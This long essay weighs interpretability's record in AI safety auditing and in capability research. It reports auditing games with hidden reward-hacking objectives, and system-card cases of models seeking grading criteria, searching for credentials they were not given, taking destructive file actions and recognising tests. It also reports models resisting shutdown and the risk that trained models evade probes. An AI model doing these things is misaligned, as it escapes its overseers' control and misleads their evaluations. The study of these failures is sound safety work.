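Suppose a coding model cheats when it can't solve a problem. It writes a program that returns exactly the answers the tests expect and presents this as a full solution. Researchers could use interpretability to find the mechanism behind the cheating, use that mechanism to predict where else the model will cheat, and then monitor or remove it.

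A search algorithm can take the first step only after someone has seen the cheating, because it needs prompts that elicit the behavior. A circuit helps predict cheating only if the same mechanism operates on inputs unlike those used to find it. If the model fakes test results by one mechanism and invents citations by another, a circuit for the faked tests won't help predict the invented citations. A monitor needs a signal that appears in nearly all cases of cheating and in few others, and that takes little compute to check while the model runs. Removing the mechanism is hardest, because the circuit has to include every backup component and nothing the model needs for honest programming.

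Gao and colleagues predicted bracket errors, and SHIFT was used to correct a classifier. Each completed part of this route on a small scale. Safety work on large models is often harder because nobody knows at the start what the unwanted behaviour is.

### The case for looking inside before release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a model that has learned to deceive may behave well whenever people test it and may lie when asked about its intentions. He wants developers to give each model a "brain scan" that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and vulnerabilities to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Developers would then address any problems with further training and scan the model again.

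Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei was more cautious in his own forecast. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within 5–10 years, but feared that very powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions, so Anthropic was working on automating the search. The company also planned to use interpretability commercially, which gives it a second reason to promote the field.

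Amodei's main evidence that such a scan could find a real problem came from an auditing game, in which a red team trains a problem into a model and other teams try to identify it. Anthropic's red team gave a model the objective of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated) and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

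It is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. Teams with sparse autoencoders won the game, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of his July 2025 podcast interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Amodei writes only that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability productively. Both accounts concern features more than complete circuits. With only four teams, nobody can separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

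### Agents as auditors

Agents can repeat the same auditing game many times from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that can chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. Working alone, the agent found the model's hidden objective in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

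Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with tests. However, Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so the success rate may not carry over to other models.

Two other agents rely on outward behaviour. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

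Sheshadri and colleagues extended the comparison to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version, for example, favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess by having it imitate answers that kept the secret. For half of the models, training also penalised confessions directly, which made those models harder to audit.

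The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table shows its overall success rate when it had chat and one other tool.

| Added tool | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with helper | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
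| User sampling, with helper | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | Fixes the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries and transcripts of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the model's activity in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Their advantage came from a second language model that wrote a varied set of prompts. Without it, the techniques did no better than chat.

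Tools that read or change a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, helped only on the easiest targets. These were the models that had learned from documents and whose secrecy training did not directly penalise confessions. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered success by three to four percentage points on models whose training did penalise confessions.

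Sparse autoencoder features helped the agent find one hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, but prefilling helped more, which shows why features need to be compared with other methods. On one of the easier models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. With the helper and prefilling, it found the behaviour in 15 runs. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. User sampling revealed the flattery in up to 15 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The feature tool recorded activity on only 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour.

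The agent also failed to follow up on good evidence. On a model that writes code to match the tests, the features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Honesty steering gave the agent false evidence by making models admit to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that stronger agents than Haiku 4.5 now exist and may use the tools better.

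These results count against Amodei's claim that developers need to see inside a model to find what it hides. But text completion, the best outside method, also had an advantage: it resembles training on documents, and it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained that way. On the models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. None of the tools in the comparison searched for circuits.

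### Internal analyses in system cards

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an audit should find, but planted behaviours may be unlike the problems that arise in ordinary training. Evidence about problems from ordinary training comes mainly from system cards, in which developers describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic credits its conversational agent with finding several of the behaviours described in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss".

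By April 2026, Anthropic was using sparse autoencoder features to monitor a model during training. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. It periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

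In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it planned to empty them instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it did so. Anthropic worried that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions. It says it sometimes fixed training problems found this way, which is a direct safety gain from features. In both cases, though, the suspicious action was visible in the transcript. The features helped reviewers find it, so their value depends on how well another language model could have found it by reading the transcripts.

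Anthropic also looked for the causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete. It took transcripts that ended just before such an action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them many times. The researchers strengthened or weakened directions in the model's activations and measured how often the destructive action followed. Strengthening directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while strengthening directions for frustration or caution had the opposite effect.

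A feature's causal effects can also differ from what its label suggests. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the same feature also reduced it, because the model more often refused to continue. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the unsafe act and the fact that the act is bad. A developer who assumed that more of this feature always meant more danger could make the model behave worse by suppressing it in another setting.

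Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still took some reckless or destructive actions, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware of transgressing. For Mythos Preview, the evidence of this awareness came from features and from activation verbalizers, models trained to describe another model's activity in words. Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, and it treats a concept as solid evidence only when it recurs in their descriptions.

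When a model recognises that it is being tested, internal methods can provide evidence that questioning alone cannot, because they can change the model's activity while keeping the prompt the same. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting this model's representations of being evaluated modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions. Ordinary tests may therefore make the model look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic suggests that wondering about a test may instead be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, in which case the inhibition removed a useful safeguard.

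Another way to address the problem is to make the test more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tools and codebases. By the study's measure, its transcripts then passed for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Finding circuits faster would not improve this figure.

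*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) argues that Anthropic still underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It adds that the evaluators are largely from the same model family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the monitoring of Mythos Preview, because Claude decided which transcripts people would see.

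### Simple probes and Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler method, the linear probe. A probe takes the activations $x$ at one place in the model and computes

$$s = w \cdot x + b.$$

Researchers train the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ on labelled examples, in this case harmful and harmless prompts, and flag a prompt when $s$ is high enough. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that probes detected harmful prompts better than more sophisticated methods, including sparse autoencoders. The probes reached 99.9% accuracy, even on jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals. They are also cheap enough to run on everything a model does, whereas having a language model read each exchange might cost 100 times as much. The sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 family of models took 20 petabytes of storage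 and about as much computation as training GPT-3.

Even at 99.9% accuracy, the probe needs other safeguards alongside it. If it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, it would raise about ten false alarms for every harmful prompt it caught. It could still save a great deal of computation if it were used to select which prompts a more compute-intensive monitor checks.

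A probe needs labelled examples of the thing it detects, and an auditor looking for an unknown problem has none. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful there because they produce a list of features without anyone specifying what to look for. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to monitor Mythos Preview, but mostly for concepts chosen in advance, and it selected the features using contrasting examples that could also have trained a probe.

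Nanda's team moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and now starts with the simplest method that might work. When Palisade Research showed models resisting shutdown while they solved maths problems, his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The models reasoned that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing the problems. They stopped resisting when told that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, so the team ended the project without using any methods that look inside the model. Nanda warns that chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and that future models may stop reasoning in readable text.

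He also argues that neither interpretability nor any other approach will reliably find deceptive AI. If researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, and a new model might deceive in a way that leaves different traces. The success rates in *AuditBench* give a sense of how weak a negative result can be. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model has a hidden problem or has none, and uses a method that finds a real problem 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability of a problem falls only to

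$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.42}{0.5 \times 0.42 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.30.$$

Nanda still thinks a moderately reliable interpretability method would be very valuable alongside other methods that fail in different ways. He describes his view as a shift from a low chance of an enormous benefit to a high chance of a moderate one. He and Amodei agree that scans are worth improving, but disagree about whether a scan could justify confidence by itself.

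### The 2023 critique and the replies

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) had already questioned whether the field would help safety at all. Charbel-Raphaël argued that people who want to achieve something with interpretability can probably achieve it better without, and that using it to detect deception is infeasible. This is partly because finding a feature for lying doesn't show that a model lies, since a model needs some representation of lies just to recognise them in a novel.

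In a later review of the critique, Charbel-Raphaël withdrew some of it. He wrote that "out of reach" had become too strong and that sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well. But he still could not name a mechanistic method that outperformed ordinary ones at a practical goal on a realistic task, with one possible exception. The company Sieve claimed that steering with features controlled a model more precisely than other methods, particularly when prompts were too long for the model to follow its instructions. He also pointed out that a sparse autoencoder trained only on a model's normal behaviour would miss a deception feature that activates only after a secret trigger.

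Richard Ngo, replying to the original post, objected to judging new science by uses that people can already name. He pointed out that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding it, and he considers interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. This is a good argument for doing some interpretability research, but not for choosing it over other methods to audit a model this year. Ngo also agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field.

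Evidence since then supports the critique for audits, where methods that work from outside the model usually did better. The critique is less convincing for experiments that require changing a model's internal state, such as the one on evaluation awareness. The gains in those experiments came from directions and features, so they give little support to the search for circuits.

### An agenda for testing the whole route

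*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026) proposes building and testing every step from a question about a model to a verified correction. For example, a doctor might ask why a medical model advised against surgery. An agent would form hypotheses, find the components responsible, test its interpretation and explain it in medical terms. If the doctor objected that the model gave too much weight to age, the agent would compare several edits, apply the least harmful one permanently and check for side effects.

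This would answer part of the 2023 critique, because Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert catch an error. The planned tests use models with planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. The system would have to detect the behaviour without being told what to look for, then locate, explain and remove it. The comparison groups include experts who see only the model's answers and experts who also see its chain of thought. The agenda is a proposal and has no results yet.

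Barez treats a successful correction as the best evidence that the system found the right components. An example Nanda gave in the same interview shows why this is not enough. Researchers had edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to the tower in Rome. But when a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". The edit had overridden the old fact with a stronger signal instead of replacing it. Barez plans to test for side effects and for behaviours that return in another form. His claim that no prompt could restore a behaviour after its components are gone holds only if the system has found all of them, including the backups.

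### Where faster circuit discovery would help

Faster circuit discovery would help most when developers have already seen a problem and want to know what causes it. Many of the destructive actions in the Mythos Preview transcripts happen at an identifiable step, so researchers could write matched prompts and search for the circuit behind the decision. They could use the result to check whether two incidents have the same cause and to find new situations in which to test the model.

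Faster circuit search would also help researchers study how training changes a behaviour. Anthropic had difficulty tracing such changes in Mythos Preview to particular representations, partly because a feature's causal effects often changed during training. Comparing circuits would require several searches at each stage, because results vary from run to run. Studying ten behaviours at ten stages of training, with three repeats, would take 300 searches. Edge Pruning took 1,120 GPU-hours on CodeLlama-13B, so 300 searches at that rate would take 336,000 GPU-hours. EAP would take about 200 GPU-hours, based on a rough estimate of 40 GPU-minutes per search on the same model. EAP therefore makes the study feasible, provided that its circuits are good enough to compare.

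Removing a known behaviour would benefit less. Speed allows more checks for backup components, but it doesn't supply a test that shows none remain.

To monitor a known kind of harm, developers mainly need good labelled examples and a detector that takes little compute to run. They might improve the detector by using a circuit to decide where in the model to place it, but the result would have to outperform a probe that researchers can train without knowing the circuit.

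Faster circuit discovery would help least with finding unknown problems, because it needs a known behaviour to start from. An auditor first has to make the suspicious behaviour appear, and in *AuditBench* varied prompts did this better than internal tools. Circuit discovery could then help explain the behaviour.

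## What interpretability has given capability research

Developers who want a more capable model have an easier target than auditors, because they can quickly check whether a change worked by looking at training loss or benchmark scores. Interpretability can help them in four ways. Understanding how networks do something can suggest a new architecture. Diagnosing what goes wrong inside a model can lead to better training or data. Knowing which parts of a computation matter can make a model cheaper to run. Developers can also use a signal from a model's activations as a reward during training.

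The best-known example concerns architecture. The designers of H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the transformer, drew on research into induction heads.

### Induction heads and the H3 layer

Induction heads, which also appear in the IOI circuit, continue patterns from earlier in the text. When "Harry Potter" first appears, a previous-token head records at "Potter" that "Harry" came before it. When "Harry" appears again, the induction head finds that record and copies "Potter" to the output. This works even for names the model never saw in training, so it lets a model learn from its prompt.

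Attention is a compute-intensive way to do this. It compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model (SSM) instead keeps a running summary of fixed size:

$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i + D\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $x_i$ is the summary, and $y_i$ is the output. For a text of $n$ tokens, the computation grows roughly as $n \log n$. SSMs did well on audio and time series but were worse than transformers at language.

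To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They cite Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. In the induction task, a special marker appears twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models in per cent.

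| Model | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (SSM) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (SSM) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering what followed a particular token, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed H3 to supply both. Its layer computes three projections of the input, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, as attention does, and combines them as

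$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the recall example, the shift SSM holds the last few inputs, so when the model reads "2", it still has a record that "a" came just before. Multiplying by $V$ uses that record to let the value "2" through. The diagonal SSM stores the value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by $Q$ releases it when "a" appears again. The shift SSM therefore does roughly what a previous-token head does in a transformer.

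The design also helped with real text. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0, closing nearly 90% of the gap between Gated State Spaces (24.0) and a transformer (20.6).

H3 beat the transformer only when it kept two attention layers, which lowered its perplexity to 19.6. But Gated State Spaces, which had barely beaten random guessing on the induction task, reached 19.8 with two attention layers. When both models had attention, the design inspired by induction heads lowered perplexity by only another 0.2.

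Fu and colleagues trained hybrid models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. This speedup comes from the fixed-size summary, which SSMs already had before H3.

### Hyena and what followed

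*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the H3 paper, describes its tests as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. It makes the recall task harder by using longer texts and more symbols, and adds tasks such as counting and arithmetic. Hyena replaces H3's two SSMs with any number of long learned filters, alternating with multiplications. On recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

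A Hyena model with 355 million parameters nearly matched a GPT model's perplexity on the Pile (9.2 compared with 9.1) using about 18% less training computation. Hyena was 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on those below roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The language models Poli and colleagues tested all had fewer than a billion parameters.

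Interpretability may have helped capability research most by supplying tests that need little compute. To the researchers' surprise, architectures ranked the same on these small tests as on the Pile, so a team could discard a bad design without training a large model. Only some of the tests came from research on induction heads, though. Fu and colleagues credit one of them, associative recall, to a 2016 paper that predates the transformer.

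H3 and Hyena did not replace the transformer, but work on SSMs continued. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites H3 and Mamba, a later SSM that Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, developed with Albert Gu. It also cites *Repeat After Me: Transformers Are Better Than State Space Models at Copying* (2024). Copying is close to what the induction task tests, and it remains a weakness of SSMs because a summary of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ texts. No SSM can therefore reproduce every text that contains more information than its summary holds. H3 solved induction on sequences of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 20, which are well below this limit.

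### How much H3 proves

In 2023, AI safety researchers argued on a public forum about whether H3 was the first real example of a capability externality. This was part of a wider debate about whether to publish interpretability research.

People who worried that interpretability would speed up capability research pointed out that the H3 paper credits work on induction heads, and that its method could allow much longer contexts. One of them argued that far more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to make models safer. On this view, broad research into how transformers work will mostly help capabilities, because they are easier to improve than safety and more people are trying to improve them, while research focused on a model's values would be safer.

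Sceptics replied that none of the earlier improvements credited to interpretability had contributed to the leading models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as models grow, with a few exceptions such as residual connections and better ways to encode a token's position. Another participant objected to the claim that easier problems benefit more. A new idea may add little to capabilities if there are already many ways to improve them, but it could matter a great deal for a problem that has no workable ideas yet.

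The H3 results support part of each side's case. The tasks exposed a weakness, and fixing it improved perplexity on ordinary text, so interpretability contributed more than a citation. But most of the benefit disappeared when the competing model also had two attention layers. The sceptics conceded that a short list of failures is weak evidence, since one idea that still worked at scale could outweigh all the others. Research on attention sinks has since produced a stronger candidate for such an idea.

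### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, and copy little from it. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while working on a failure in long conversations. Developers can save memory by storing only the most recent tokens, but models start producing nonsense once the first tokens drop out.

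The formula for attention weights explains the failure. If token $j$ has score $s_j$, its weight is $e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Suppose the first token has a score of 6 and 100 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The first token gets $403/(403+100)$, or about 80% of the weight, and the others share the remaining 20%. If the developer deletes the first token, the others share 100%, so the head copies five times as much irrelevant information.

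The remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones. MIT HAN Lab, which developed the method, says this keeps models stable for more than 4 million tokens. StreamingLLM lets a model run for longer but doesn't extend its memory, because the model still can't use anything that has dropped out of its window. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, the team also trained a 160-million-parameter model with a dedicated sink token. That model needed only this token to stay stable, instead of the several that an ordinary model needed.

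In both cases the analysis came before the improvement, as it did in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), which traced a few huge activations to attention heads that learn to do nothing. To ignore irrelevant tokens completely, these heads push their attention scores to extremes, which produces the huge values elsewhere in the network. Developers can save memory and computation by storing each activation as one of 256 levels, but huge values make this inaccurate. If activations range from −1,000 to 1,000, the levels are about 8 apart, so a value of 1 becomes 0. The paper proposed two changes to attention, one of them a gate on the head's output, that let a head do nothing without extreme scores. Models trained with these changes could use 256 levels throughout and performed as well as models without them, sometimes better.

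### Gated attention

Two years later, the Qwen team at Alibaba tested gates on much larger models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants, including models with 15 billion parameters in total. The best version multiplies a head's output $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's residual stream $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

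The function $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 suppresses the head's output, so the head no longer needs a sink. The table shows how some variants affected perplexity and the share of attention on the first token.

| Variant | Perplexity | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One output gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
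| Gate on the values, before attention combines them | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Separate output gates limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

The best version also raised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8, and on school maths problems from 52.9 to 55.3. Using the same number of added parameters for extra attention heads instead lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Gates also made training more stable. At one high learning rate, the ordinary model failed to train, while the gated model improved.

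Removing the sink can't explain most of the improvement in perplexity. The shared gate produced 85% of the improvement while leaving 30.1% of attention on the first token, and the limited gate produced nearly half while leaving the sink almost intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to an extra nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one.

Sinks may matter more for long texts. A gated model and an ordinary one scored about the same on a long-context test at 32,000 tokens. When the team extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that ordinary models depend on sinks that adapt badly to the change, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

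The researchers did most of their analysis after finding the improvement. They had noticed that an earlier architecture, which used gates to choose between groups of heads, still performed better when there was only one group. They therefore tested gates separately, found the best position by experiment, and then investigated why it worked. However, they name *Quantizable Transformers* as the closest earlier work, so an idea that began with an analysis of idle heads was already available.

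Unlike H3, research on attention sinks has influenced models from large developers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), which adds that the reason removing sinks helps is "still unclear". MIT HAN Lab reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a built-in sink mechanism. Xiangming Gu, who studies how sinks arise, says both were designed with sinks in mind. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) adopts gates specifically to reduce sinks. But *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that Qiu and colleagues' models differ in architecture and context length from those that companies now deploy.

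### Diagnosing problems in training

There are fewer clear cases in which diagnosing a model's internals led to better training or data. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), who is broadly optimistic about the field, gives an older example from image recognition. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus devised a way to see what the individual parts of an image classifier respond to, and used it to find a better classifier. Potts also describes a recent case in which interpretability apparently played no part. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed it in the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions.

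A diagnosis based on a model's internals can also be misleading. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on attempts at reasoning problems that earned high or low rewards. The resulting features distinguish the two groups, but they may detect whether a solution is complete rather than whether its reasoning is sound. A developer who used these features to select training data might get finished answers more often without getting better reasoning.

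### Rewards from inside the model

Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Checking a long biography for false claims takes much more work, because another model has to search the web for each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tried to replace most of that checking with probes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked claims made by Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, and the team trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Other probes then score the withdrawal or correction, and the reward combines that score with ratings for clarity and relevance.

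The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the text, which made Gemma more careful in what it wrote next. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 10 from Gemma making fewer false claims without help. These figures include the effect of choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections each time. With the same monitor and inserted corrections but no training, the original Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims, so the monitor accounts for a large part of the result.

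The trained model made about as many claims as before, so it had not merely become more cautious. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a fall in MMLU from 69.2 to 67.2, so the training improved one ability rather than general capability. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the results, although Prasad and colleagues checked some of its judgements by hand.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything. They also found evidence that the activations contain information Gemma doesn't express well in words. When the probes were used to pick the best of 256 corrections, their picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma made by rating its own answers.

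Here the analysis came first, since the reward would not exist without the probes. But the team did not need to know how Gemma represents truth, and they traced no circuit for it. Training against a probe risks teaching a model to evade it, which could make the probe useless for safety monitoring. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can influence the reward only through the text it writes. They found no sign of evasion, but say that more training might produce it.

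Probes require labels for a chosen concept. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds a reward model on sparse autoencoder features and uses GPT-4o to describe them, because there are too many for people to label. Among the features associated with answers people prefer, one responds to structured technical reasoning and another to ethical considerations. The descriptions could help a developer see which qualities the reward model scores highly, but they don't by themselves make the model trained with it more capable.

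### What would settle the historical dispute

Potts argues that interpretability has already improved models many times. Besides H3, he cites BASED, a later architecture that drew on induction heads, and extra "register" tokens that improved vision transformers. He credits the study of attention, including attention sinks, with "numerous fundamental improvements". One participant in a 2023 forum discussion claimed nearly the opposite, that transparency research had produced almost no capability externalities, and challenged others to name one leading advance it had decisively influenced.

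Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Potts counts informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability, which includes much ordinary machine learning research. The forum participant proposed measuring whether each method improves safety scores, general capability scores or both. This test would detect a probe that raises benchmark scores, but not an idea that other researchers turn into a new architecture years later. The claim also predates gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next and is harder to defend now. However, Potts does not measure how much the analysis contributed to any of his examples.

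Citations don't establish that interpretability led to a capability gain, because researchers also cite work that merely resembles their own. Better evidence would include a dated record showing that the analysis came before the design. Researchers should also have used the analysis to predict which changes would work and which would fail. An experiment should show that the gain came from removing the mechanism the analysis identified, and that the gain disappears when the mechanism is restored. Finally, a team with the same budget but without the analysis should take longer to find the improvement. Nobody appears to have run that comparison for any of these cases.

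| Case | Did the analysis come first? | Does the gain depend on the proposed mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | Yes | Partly; little advantage remains once a rival also has attention |
| Hyena | Yes, as a source of test tasks | Unclear; it also changed the filters |
| StreamingLLM | Yes | Yes; models fail without the first tokens and recover with them |
| Gates and clipping in *Quantizable Transformers* | Yes | Probably; huge activations shrink and compression works |
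| Qwen's gated attention | Mostly no | Not for most of the gain in perplexity |
| Goodfire's rewards | Yes | Yes for the probes, but the method needs no account of a mechanism |

StreamingLLM has the strongest case for depending on interpretability, and it made models more efficient to run without improving their reasoning. Gated attention brought broader gains, but the evidence that they came from understanding attention sinks is weaker.

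None of these six cases involved automated circuit discovery. H3 came out before ACDC, and the later work relied on attention maps, experiments with variants, and probes. The closest use of automation was having GPT-4o label features for a reward model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) offers a circuit for sinks, but it appeared nearly three years after *Quantizable Transformers* proposed a way to avoid them.

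## Whether automation would speed up both, and how fast

People did most of the research behind the safety and capability gains described so far. If agents did it instead, a developer could buy far more of it. The argument that this would quickly speed up safety and capability research alike has three premises:

1. AI agents can do interpretability research, or will be able to soon.
2. More research effort produces more understanding of how models work.
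3. The same understanding makes models both safer and more capable.

None of these gives the size of the speed-up, which depends on how fast the agents work and even more on how much work they leave to people.

### The work that agents leave over

Suppose agents take over a share $p$ of a project's working time and do it $s$ times as fast as people did. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

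$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives these speed-ups:

| Share automated | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If agents do 30% of the work, the project speeds up by a factor of only about 1.4, even when they work 100 times as fast as people. If they do 90%, agents that work 10 times as fast as people speed it up by a factor of 5.3. A factor of 90 would require agents to do nearly all the work, including choosing the questions and judging the answers.

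Automation can also create work. If people spend 20% of the original project time checking what the agents did, the 5.3-fold speedup falls to $1/(0.1 + 0.09 + 0.2)$, or about 2.6. Goodfire already describes checking as its main bottleneck. Waiting also limits the speedup, because reading results faster doesn't shorten the training run that produced them. A developer can finish more projects by running many agents in parallel, but this doesn't speed up a project much when each experiment depends on the last.

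### What agents can already do

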